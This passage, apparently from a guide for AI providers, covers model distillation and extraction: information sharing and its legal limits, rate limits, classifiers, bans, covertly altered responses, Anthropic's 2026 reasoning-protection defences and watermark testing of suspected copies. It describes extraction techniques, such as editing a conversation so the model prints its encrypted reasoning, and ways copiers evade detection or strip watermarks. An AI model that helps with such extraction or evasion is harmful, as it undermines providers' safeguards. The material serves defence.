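Government agencies can combine reports from several companies and use legal powers to obtain records from payment firms and hosting companies. Kratsios also promised that the government would share information with companies. Axios reports that the administration planned to tell American AI companies about the tactics used in these campaigns, and ASIS International lists better private-sector coordination among the administration's plans.

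SecureWorld observes that the advisory calls for developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to share information, but names neither an organiser nor the legal protection participants would need. The Frontier Model Forum covers part of this for its members. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* reports that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a broader information-sharing centre, partly to deal with distillation.

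### What privacy and competition law allow

In the European Union, a network address or card identifier that someone could link to a person is personal data, so a provider needs a legal ground for sharing it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the provider can rely on its legitimate interests, and the regulation's preamble gives network security as an example. The provider must still show that it needs to share the data and that the customer's interests do not outweigh its own. This will be easier to show for a card identifier from a fraudulent account than for the text of prompts, which may contain somebody else's medical history. If the recipient is outside the European Union, the rules on international transfers also apply.

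Providers can reduce the data they reveal by sharing hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from the original data. Two companies that hash the same email address get the same code, so they can find a match without exchanging the address. This doesn't make the data anonymous, because anyone with a list of a billion email addresses could hash them all within minutes and look for the code. Adding a key that only the participants know prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the participants.

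In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators of a cybersecurity threat. They must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, so a campaign that used stolen cards or broke through a technical protection is more likely to qualify than one that only sent too many queries. The Act first lapsed in September 2025 and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

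Competition law is a concern because the companies best placed to help one another are rivals. The Slop reports that AI companies are unsure what existing antitrust guidance allows them to share and would like the government to clarify it. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They meant technical details such as the signatures of malicious software, but a card identifier linked to a competitor's staff is more sensitive.

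The safest approach is for providers to share the details of a campaign but decide separately how to respond. If several providers agree to refuse a customer, they risk being accused of organising a boycott, particularly if the customer is also a competitor. Each provider should investigate its own accounts and record its own reasons for closing any. Providers should not share prices, release plans or how much each customer spends. An indicator can reveal this information by accident, for example if it includes the number of tokens a large account bought.

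### What a smaller company can use

The invented company can use the published descriptions straight away because they cover behaviour it can look for in its own records. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately. This is a useful sign for a company that sells by API, although a customer moving a working product from another provider will look the same. Their advice to compare usage with the price of a subscription does not help a company that charges by the token.

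Anthropic found that operators most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. If the invented company offers free credits to similar groups, it should check those accounts first. The agencies' advisory uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The company can also describe its findings in the catalogue's terms so that other security teams can compare them with their own.

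It can't use the indicators themselves, because the companies that hold them have not published them. It is also too small to join the Frontier Model Forum, and it can't force a payment firm to reveal who is behind a card. It can ask its cloud host to agree by contract to search for linked accounts on request, and it can report a campaign to the FBI or CISA, but neither step is certain to identify who ran the campaign.

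Buying transcripts of a model's conversations from resellers prevents attribution at companies of any size. ClawBeat reports that some developers bought Claude transcripts this way. The conversations came from people using the model for their own purposes, so the provider's logs contain no campaign and no record of the buyer.

The invented company will therefore often have to settle for finding, with high confidence, that one unknown operator controls these 41 accounts. That is enough to enforce its terms and warn others. If it publicly named a competitor based on the 89% calculated earlier, it would have an 11% chance of accusing the wrong company, and with $7.3 million in yearly revenue it could struggle to pay for a resulting defamation case.

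## Choosing a response to suspected extraction

A provider usually has to respond to suspected extraction before it is sure that the customer is copying the model. Its options range from asking for identification to secretly changing the answers it sends. Each makes copying somewhat harder but also harms the customer if the suspicion is wrong.

### What each option costs

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to open. If a convincing false identity costs $50, a copier with 100 accounts pays an extra $5,000, which is small compared with the $144,200 in the exposure estimate. With 1,000 accounts, it pays an extra $50,000. Honest customers lose a few minutes and some privacy, and a few will buy elsewhere. If checking everyone cost the invented company 2% of its sales, it would lose about $88,000 in margin a year, as much as the lower estimate of its expected loss from extraction. It should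 therefore check only accounts that look suspicious or that come through routes copiers favour, such as free credits. Resellers need a separate check. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that since 20 November a business has needed OpenAI's approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

Rate limits slow a copier down without cutting anyone off. The copier in the running example wants about 16,700 answers a day. If the invented company capped new accounts at 2,000 requests a day, four times its average customer's use, the copier would need nine accounts instead of one. A copier who already uses 100 accounts would never reach the cap, so limits achieve little unless new accounts are expensive. The limits mostly hurt customers who are moving a busy product from another provider, and the company can raise the cap for them on request.

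Hiding or summarising the reasoning trace makes each answer less useful for training. In Anthropic's own test, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. 日本時事新聞 reports scores from the OpenAI experiment mentioned in the exposure estimate. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the student trained on summaries 26.2%. On a second test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. Both results come from the setting that allowed the longest reasoning. When OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Summaries therefore remove part of what a copier gains, but not in every use. They also disadvantage all customers, because developers can no longer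 read the full working to find out why an answer went wrong.

Blocking means refusing individual requests that look like extraction. A copier who is blocked loses an answer and has to try again, while a customer blocked by mistake gets an error in the middle of their work. Blocking suits attempts to expose hidden reasoning, because their content is recognisable, but it does not suit copying that uses ordinary questions.

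Charging for blocked requests makes those repeated tries expensive. If each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeeds, the average cost of a success is

c / s.

In OpenAI's internal tests, described earlier, s was 54.0% for attacks on one model and 0.2% for attacks on its successor. At the invented company's price of one cent an answer, a successful attempt would cost about 2 cents at the higher rate and $5 at the lower one. At the lower rate, 500,000 traces would therefore cost $2.5 million. If blocked attempts were free, the copier would pay one cent per success at either rate. The real cost would be lower than $5, because a copier can reuse a working method until the provider notices.

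A ban forces the copier to open a new account and deprives it of the answers that the old one would have collected. An account that sends 167 requests a day collects about 1,500 answers if the provider takes nine days to ban it, but only 14 if the ban comes within two hours. At 14 answers per account, the copier would need about 36,000 accounts to reach 500,000 answers. It could respond by sending requests as fast as possible from the start, but a cap on new accounts helps to counter this. A ban may also completely disable the product of an innocent customer who has built the model into it.

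### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's October announcement is the fullest public account of a provider combining these responses. Most of the measures protect Claude's reasoning.

The first change restricts how customers can reuse that reasoning. Claude's API returns it as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with each new message so that the model has the full context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print the block by editing the earlier conversation. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let the model continue without the block.

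Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. It later extended the check to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. Several models can now read a block only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a copier to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects honest customers, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes private information in the reasoning.

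The next layer is a two-stage classifier, a pair of models that look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in a system built to stop other kinds of misuse. A model that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate model. The first model can then make more mistakes without annoying customers, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

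The overall false-positive rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the share of its false positives that the second stage confirms. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of the invented company's legitimate requests and the second stage wrongly confirms 4% of those. The company would recheck 40,000 legitimate requests a day and wrongly block 1,600, or 0.08% of all legitimate requests. If the second check needed half as much computing as the original answer, running it on every request would increase total computing by 50%, but running it on 2% of requests would increase it by only 1%.

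Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, 许 reports, it has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

Anthropic estimates from early evidence that these methods cut the data harvested by copiers by 90 to 99%. A 90% fall leaves the copier with ten times as much data as a 99% fall. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which leaves out ordinary answers, grades and tool requests. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers only Anthropic's own platform. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, describes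 a fall in "suspected" extraction, which is more careful wording because a copier whose new method escapes notice would lower the count as much as one who gave up.

Even a 99% fall may leave enough traces to teach a narrow skill. A copier who once collected 500,000 traces would still get 5,000, and Khilar's small student model improved by 10.4 points on school mathematics after training on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the defences stopped the methods copiers were using in autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence about the methods they will try next.

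Some of the burden falls on honest developers. Many applications shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, or add reminders and change tools partway through, and all of these can now cause errors. A developer can avoid the errors by letting the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. Anthropic offers replacement tools for the common cases. OpenAI made a similar change for GPT-6.2, and 日本時事新聞 notes that losing the reasoning there can also mean longer waits and worse answers.

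According to its own statement, quoted by 许, Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue, amounting to trillions of tokens, by turning copiers away. At the invented company's price, each trillion output tokens would bring in $10 million, though much of the rejected traffic was probably cheaper input. Anthropic observes that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and copiers are paying customers. Those incentives are weaker for a specialised company, because the copier in the exposure estimate would spend $11,000 on queries, while the copy might cost the invented company $438,000 a year in margin.

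### Counting the wrongly blocked requests

At the invented company, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block up to 2,000 of the 2 million legitimate requests made each day. Spread evenly over 4,000 accounts, that is one blocked request per customer every two days. The blocks would probably fall unevenly, because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of work. If 20 customers received all the blocks, each would lose 100 requests a day, a fifth of an average customer's use.

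Software agents suffer more than people who type questions, since one refusal can interrupt a whole task. If a task takes 50 requests and errors are independent, the chance that at least one legitimate request fails is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A customer whose tasks fail one time in twenty will notice, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of its requests.

As with alarms, the share of blocks that are justified depends on how much extraction is under way. If a copier sends 16,700 recognisable attempts a day and the classifier catches them all, about 89% of blocks are correct. If no campaign is under way, every blocked request comes from an innocent customer. The company should therefore have someone read a random sample of blocked requests each week and estimate the share that were blocked wrongly, rather than judge the classifier by how much it blocks.

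At one cent per answer, 2,000 wrongly blocked requests a day would cost customers only $20 a day in total. Paying for a refusal is still irritating, but the company could mostly avoid this by waiving the charge for each account's first 20 blocked requests a month. An average account sends 15,000 requests a month, so at a 0.1% error rate, 15 would be wrongly blocked. A copier with 100 accounts would get only 2,000 free attempts a month.

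The invented company shouldn't assume that it can achieve 0.1%, because Anthropic's classifier only has to recognise attempts to expose hidden reasoning. A provider should also be wary of attack success rates published without the rate of legitimate requests blocked by mistake, because a system that refused every request would prevent every attack from succeeding. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI reduced the success rate of attacks on reasoning in a current conversation from 22.9% to 0.9%, but published no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

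Developers of any size can follow some of OpenAI's advice, such as keeping a record of every attack that worked and retrying them all after each update.

### Changing answers without telling the customer

The remaining option is an altered response, an answer that the provider deliberately changes or degrades because it suspects extraction. A copier may keep paying for subtly worse answers that damage the student model, whereas an error would alert them to change methods. In February, Anthropic was working on making Claude's outputs less useful to copiers.

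In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that providers alter their responses. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, lists this among three immediate steps for providers that suspect malicious distillation. According to CyberInsider, the agencies' detailed guidance is to consider subtle degradation for "high-confidence" activity. The difference matters because if one alarm in four is real, as in the earlier example, a provider that acted on suspicion alone would mostly deceive innocent customers.

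The agencies advise against telling the suspect, but they want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. If a provider mistook evaluators' tests for extraction and secretly altered the answers, the evaluators would publish results about a model that no ordinary customer uses. An evaluator testing medical advice, for example, might report dangerous errors that the provider had inserted on purpose. Informing evaluators protects only those the provider knows about, not a university group testing the model from an ordinary account.

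A paying customer is in a worse position than the evaluator, because it may act on the answers. Suppose the invented company wrongly suspects an average customer and deliberately gives it wrong answers to 30% of its queries. The customer would receive 150 wrong answers a day, or 2,100 in two weeks, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. If the company sells medical or financial advice, some of those errors could harm people who have no dealings with it. The company might also break consumer-protection law by charging for a service it has secretly made worse.

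Innocent customers are also less likely than copiers to notice that answers have been secretly degraded or altered. CyberInsider reports that the advisory describes copiers running quality checks to detect such changes. Ordinary customers have no reason to run these checks.

Shortening an explanation or leaving out intermediate steps, while keeping the conclusion correct, is much less dangerous than any form of deliberately wrong answer. The provider can also state in its terms that it may reduce detail when it suspects extraction, which gives all customers general notice without warning a particular suspect. The experimental evidence for deliberately wrong answers is also poor.

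### How well changed answers protect a model

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of changing a teacher model's answers before a copier could train on them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model from the same family. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were mathematics, 3,000 programming and the rest general instructions. Jiang then changed the answers, trained a new student on each version and compared it with a student trained on the originals:

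effectiveness for the copier = student's score with the defence / student's score without it.

A value near 1 means the defence did almost nothing. Jiang also scored the changed answers themselves, to measure what an honest customer would lose. The table shows the results for five versions, as percentages correct. The customer columns are calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Customer, mathematics | Customer, programming |
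|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |

Rewording failed because a correct answer in different words teaches the student much the same thing. It still harmed customers, since the rewriting model sometimes broke working code. Wrong answers were an even worse trade-off in mathematics, where they lowered the customer's score by 18 points and the student's by about one. The student's drop was too small to distinguish from chance on 500 problems. Wrong answers affected the student most clearly in general conversation, where its rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. In programming, much of the deliberately wrong code still passed its tests, so the experiment provides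 little evidence about the effect of code that really is wrong.

Removing the working was the only defence that greatly reduced a student's score, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang concludes that it works by destroying content that customers also need. The customer's score of 12.6% is puzzling, however, because the mathematics test marks only the final answer, which should not change when the steps are deleted after the teacher has finished. The deletion may also have damaged many final answers. If so, the student learned from damaged data, and the test exaggerates the effect of hiding the working. The result is therefore a poor guide to commercial services that hide a reasoning trace but return a complete, explained answer.

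The study may also make some defences look weaker than they are, because it compares the students' final scores rather than their gains. If a student scored 90.0% in programming before any teaching and 91.5% afterwards, a defence that removed the entire gain would still have an effectiveness of 0.98. Students from a different family of models might also be easier to disrupt. On the other hand, Jiang's copier asked each question once and kept every answer, and a copier who discarded bad answers would do better.

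Jiang did not test methods that influence the model's choice of words so that its answers stay correct but teach a student model less. Such methods would be more attractive if they worked, because a wrongly suspected customer would lose little. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, find that further training can undo some defences that seem effective immediately after distillation. Before paying for such a method, a provider should ask for results from a student that has completed its training.

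### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can decide how much evidence a response requires by comparing what it would gain from being right with the harm it would do if wrong. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a copier, B the benefit of the response if it does, and H the harm if it does not, including the customer's own losses. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

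p > H / (H + B).

The table applies this to one account at the invented company. If a campaign uses 100 accounts and would cost the company $438,000, each account contributes about $4,400 of the loss, so no benefit in the table is higher than that. The benefits and harms are assumptions that the company should replace with its own.

| Response | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Minimum probability |
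|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| Tighter rate limit | $1,500 | $500 | 25% |
| Suspension | $4,000 | $8,000 | 67% |
| Altered responses | $2,000 | $80,000 | 98% |

Altered responses have a lower benefit than suspension because little in the tests suggests they work well. They also do more harm. A suspended customer knows at once that something is wrong and can find another supplier, but a customer who unknowingly receives altered responses may pass bad answers on to its own customers for weeks.

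The rule applies only once the analyst has established that the developer did not give permission to distil. Developers may grant permission for specialised fields such as the life sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026).

Suppose the analyst finds no innocent explanation for an alarm, and one in four such alarms is real. A 25% probability justifies an identity check, while a tighter rate limit is borderline. The analyst then finds that the account shares a payment card with accounts registered under other company names, which is 20 times as likely for a copier as for an honest customer. The odds that the customer is a copier rise from 1:3 to 20:3, a probability of 87%, and the company can suspend the account. To justify altering responses, it would need further evidence that is about six times as likely for a copier as for an honest customer. The probability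 must also refer to the account in question, not to the campaign as a whole.

The company has time to have a person review each suspension. A copier that collects 16,700 answers a day gets about 3% of the 500,000 it wants during a one-day review, and a temporary rate limit would reduce that further. The company should also choose the mildest response that is likely to work, even when the evidence would justify a stronger one. If an account stops extracting after an identity check, the company does not need to suspend it.

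Customers also need a way to appeal, because even if the 87% estimate is sound, about one in eight suspended customers will be innocent. The notice should tell the customer what the company has restricted, the general reason, and how to challenge the decision, but it need not reveal the detector or the shared card. Someone who did not make the original decision should answer the appeal within two working days, and the customer should keep access to its stored data in the meantime. If a hospital or another essential service depends on the model, the company should allow limited use until it has decided the appeal.

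An honest customer can usually support its appeal with a contract, a description of its evaluation or a call from its business telephone number. A copier can also appeal, but must reveal more about itself to do so. When an appeal succeeds, the company should restore the account, refund charges for blocked requests and record the explanation so that the same work does not trigger another alert. If it has shared the account's details as indicators, it must also send a correction to everyone who received them. Successful appeals reveal only some of the company's mistakes, because some innocent customers will leave without complaining.

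Customers can't appeal against altered responses they don't know about. If the company alters responses, someone who had no part in the investigation should review the evidence first, in addition to whoever has authority to approve the measure. The company should exclude any use in which a wrong answer could injure someone, and set a limit of perhaps seven days, after which it either suspends the account openly or restores normal service. It should also keep the original of every answer it changes so that, if the suspicion proves wrong, it can tell the customer which answers to discard and supply the originals.

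## Watermarking outputs and testing a suspected copy

A provider may discover an extraction campaign too late to stop it, or may never notice one and then see a rival release a model that looks suspiciously like its own. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. It can help the provider find out whether the rival's model learned from the provider's outputs. The provider has to add the watermark while its model is writing, because it can't mark answers that customers already hold.

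A provider that hasn't watermarked its outputs has weaker ways to test a suspected copy. It can look for mistakes the two models share, but both may have learned them from the same public data. It can also test whether the suspected copy was trained on particular texts, a technique called membership inference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most such tests did little better than chance at identifying language models' pretraining data.

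### How a provider writes and reads a watermark

A language model picks each token partly at random from its next-token probabilities, and most watermarks influence that pick. A function combines the secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The provider can recompute these numbers later.

The green-list method, from 2023, uses these numbers to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list for each window. The model then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any non-green token by e^δ. Suppose "large" and "big" each have a 50% chance, only "large" is green, and δ is 1. The chance of "large" rises to e / (e + 1), or 73%. After a different window, "big" may be green instead. If the model is 99.9% sure of a token that is not green, the same δ lowers its chance only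 to 99.7%, so text in which each next token is nearly certain carries almost no mark.

To read the watermark, a detector recomputes the green list for each window and counts the green tokens. If γ is one half, about half the tokens in unmarked text are green. If the watermark raises that to 60%, the green count in a text of n tokens is 0.2√n standard deviations above chance. That is 2 standard deviations for 100 tokens, which could easily be luck, and 6.3 for 1,000.

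Green lists change the model's probabilities, and a strong setting makes the writing worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini, avoids this by choosing each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens from its normal probabilities, and the key and window give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Each round compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The next round uses new scores. When two different tokens are compared, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, while an unmarked token has a score of 1 half the time. The detector checks for this surplus. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have picked it without the watermark. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls methods with this property distortion-free.

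### The watermark in Claude's text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic introduced the watermark to meet the new European requirement to mark AI-generated text, and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The watermark is sparse where accuracy leaves little choice of words, as in factual statements and most code, and is hard to detect in short passages.

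According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all Claude models launched since 2 August and some older ones carry the mark, whether customers use them directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes certain sampling settings.

Neither document claims that the watermark can trace a model trained on Claude's text. Anthropic says the key can show only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a given text. The company also promises that the watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation, so even a clear trace in a rival's model could not show which accounts supplied the text. The watermark also cannot be used to test the accusations Anthropic made in February or those about Alibaba's campaign from May to July, because the operators collected Claude's answers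 before its text was watermarked.

OpenAI has its own watermark, textGrain. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers it to API customers as an option. This suits customers who have to label what they publish, but someone copying the model has no reason to switch it on.

### How the mark passes to a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in the student, which the paper calls radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images. The researchers used a Llama chat model with 7 billion weights to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in different proportions and trained a student Llama model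 on each mixture. When they could inspect the student's predictions, they detected the trace even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked (p < 10⁻⁵). A model never exposed to the watermarked text would score that high less than once in 100,000 tests.

The trace is faint in the student's ordinary writing because the green lists for different windows are unrelated. Learning to prefer a green word after "early signs of" does not teach the student which words are green after other phrases. The tester should therefore use windows that probably appeared in the student's training data, and the best source of these is the provider's own record of the answers it sold.

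That record is more useful if the copier trained on a larger share of it. In the 5% experiment, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶ when one stored answer in 1,000 had been in the student's training data. It fell to 10⁻¹⁶ at one in 20 and below 10⁻³⁰ at one in ten. The invented company sells about 60 million answers a month, so a copier's 500,000 would be 0.8% of a complete record. If its analysts had already linked the copier's accounts, the company could test with only the answers sent to those accounts, most of which would be relevant. It would lose this advantage if it deleted the answers after 30 days and the rival's model appeared six months later.

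### Counting matches and computing a p-value

Suppose the invented company marks its answers with a green list of half the vocabulary, and a rival releases a similar model whose weights anyone can download. The company feeds marked answers into the rival's model and records the model's most probable next token at each position. It then uses the key to check whether that token is green for that window.

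Next it removes repeated pairs of window and prediction, because the same pair always gives the same result and counting it twice adds no evidence. It also skips any window that appeared earlier in the same text, because the model may copy the marked word that followed it there, and a model built independently would do that too.

Suppose this leaves 10,000 independent contexts, with a green prediction in 5,200. Chance would give 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so

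z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4.

An innocent model would reach a z of 4 or more about 3 times in 100,000. Counting repeated contexts can badly distort this figure. If the company had counted every context four times, it would really have 1,300 matches in 2,500 contexts, and z would be 50 / 25 = 2. An innocent model would reach a z of 2 or more about once in 44 tests.

Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula that makes fewer assumptions about how the results vary:

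p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²),

where n is the number of contexts and g is the green share observed. For 5,200 matches it gives exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000, a p-value ten times as large.

The company also has to allow for the number of models it tests. If it tests 100 innocent models, the chance that at least one reaches z = 4 is about 100 × 0.00003, or 0.3%. To keep that chance below 1%, it should require a p-value below 0.01% for each model, which here takes 5,186 matches. The 5,200 matches pass, but they would fail under the cautious formula, which gives 3.4% after correcting for the 100 models. When counting tests, the company must include every model, key and subject it tried, even those it dropped because they showed nothing.

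These p-values are averages over all the keys the company might have drawn, but in practice it uses one key for a long time. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks on unwatermarked text. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the green-list method's average rate was at most 0.9%, but on the worst collection of text, about 15% of the keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of passages. If a key's green lists happen to favour common pairs of words, ordinary writing will match them too often.

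They propose a stricter threshold, a p-value below α² / 4, to keep the overall risk at α, including the risk of having drawn a bad key. For an α of 1%, the threshold is 0.0025%, which the invented company's result of 0.0032% would narrowly miss. The formula works only for detectors whose p-values come from theory rather than from a sample of ordinary text.

Dao and colleagues tested passages rather than models, so it is unknown how large the problem is for a test like the company's. The company can measure it by running its real key on models released before it began watermarking. Those models cannot have learned from watermarked answers, so if several of them score high, the key or the test is at fault.

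### Whether marking harms the answers

*TextSeal* (Sander and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether student models learn less from watermarked answers. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model solved mathematics problems with each of three distortion-free watermarks and once without any. The team kept the correct, well-formed solutions, between 1,991 and 2,408 for each version, and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on each set. Before training, the student solved 64.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 75.5% after training on the unmarked solutions and between 75.2% and 79.9% after training on the watermarked ones. When every student received the same number of solutions, the score was 78.8% with the unmarked solutions and between 77.7% and 81.0% with the watermarked ones. A copier would therefore not notice the watermark from a student's scores.

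All three watermarks also passed to the student models. The testers detected TextSeal, the team's own design, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, but under the easiest possible conditions. They had the student's weights and the exact solutions it was trained on, and every solution carried the watermark.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, from February 2026, addresses a harder case in which the tester has neither the weights nor the training data. Xu and colleagues strengthen the trace by favouring green tokens that a student is likely to absorb. Since the provider does not know the copier's student, it uses a small stand-in model. If q(t) is the stand-in's probability for token t, G(t) is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and L is the total probability of all green tokens, then the adjustment to each token's score is proportional to

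q(t) × (G(t) − L).

Suppose the stand-in gives 50% to one green token, 10% to another and 40% to a token that is not green. L is 0.6, so the adjustments are +0.20, +0.04 and −0.24. An ordinary green list would damage the text more because it would boost the unlikely green token as much as the likely one.

In the hardest setting, the student also came from a different model family than the stand-in. The team trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. With the threshold set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the new method caught 55% of the marked students and the green list caught 24%. Even with no errors in 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is too high for testing many models.

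Watermarking also made the answers worse. At the strengths compared, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the green list, compared with around 80% at weaker settings of both. No company could degrade its answers that much for all its customers, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the request streams they suspect of extraction. Marking is then an altered response, and the invented company would need about as much evidence for it as for any other. The earlier estimate put that threshold at a 98% probability of extraction.

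### Testing through an API

Most commercial rivals keep their weights private, so a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. The older test counts favoured tokens in the answers, which works only where token windows from the marked text recur. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a test that does not depend on exact repetition.

They first collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts on one subject. For each answer, they calculate how the weights of a small model of their own would have to change to make that answer more likely. The average of these changes is a direction, and a mark in the answers shifts it slightly. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used in service. All these directions look similar at first because the answers share a subject and a format,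 so the team removes the part that answers from unmarked models have in common. They then rank the keys by how closely each direction matches the suspect's:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1).

If the real key comes first out of 1,000, p is 0.001.

The team tested this on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, all trained on mathematics solutions that carried the TextSeal watermark. The table shows the percentage of students that each test detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

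| Preceding tokens in the watermark's window | New test | Older token count |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79 | 29 |
| Two | 66 | 12 |
| Three | 45 | 1 |

These results apply when all the student's training examples carried the mark. In a separate experiment with the three-token window, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the examples were marked, and caught over 90% of students once 75% were. Detection also depends on the subject of the test questions. With a false-positive rate of 1%, and without the system prompt used in training, the test caught 83% of students on new problems from the collection they had trained on. It caught 38% and 10% on two other collections of mathematics problems, 4% on programming and 1% on conversation. A tester therefore has to guess what the copier wanted to copy, and the exposure estimate is the natural starting point.

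Developers rarely release a student straight after distillation, so Chang and colleagues also tested how later training affects the trace. The trace survived reinforcement learning, after which the test still detected at least 93% of students at the 1% rate. It also survived mild forms of compression that kept the model usable. Further training on unmarked worked examples cut detection to between 1% and 4%, although a test of the weights using the original training solutions still found the trace in at least 95% of these students. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training also hid the mark from the API test. A low score through an API therefore does not rule out copying. Real detection rates are probably lower than those in the table, because commercial developers mix many sources of data and train in several stages.

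The suspect's answers come to about a million tokens, which would cost $10 at the invented company's price. Preparing the decoys would cost more, because running 512 prompts under 1,000 keys means generating 512,000 answers. These would be worth $5,120 at the company's own price, about what the copier paid for its data. The number of decoys also limits how low the p-value can go. With 999 decoys, the minimum is 0.1%, which becomes 10% after a correction for 100 models. Lowering the corrected minimum to 1% would take 9,999 decoys and ten times the preparation.

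The company should therefore test a few models it already has some reason to suspect. If one model in 100 were a copy and the company tested them all at a 1% false-positive rate, the three-token test would catch the copy 65% of the time and wrongly flag about one other model. Only 40% of the flagged models would be copies. At a 0.1% rate, the test would catch the copy 45% of the time, but 82% of the flagged models would be copies.

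### What each kind of access allows

A tester with no access to the suspected model may still find text that the model generated. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this case by having a marked teacher model continue 40,000 passages, training a student model on the results and running the detector on the student's own output. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of texts from students of two different teachers, against about 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. These rates do not carry over to an ordinary watermark, because the mark was built into the teacher's weights to identify stolen copies and the student trained only on the teacher's output. In practice, the tester must also be sure which model generated the published text.

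| What the tester has | How the test works | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the copier's training answers | Read the student's prediction at each position in those answers | Very strong traces, most of which survived later training |
| Weights only | Do the same with other marked answers on the same subjects | Detection with 5% of training text marked |
| API access | Compare the student's answers with answers under real and decoy keys | 45% to 79% of students caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
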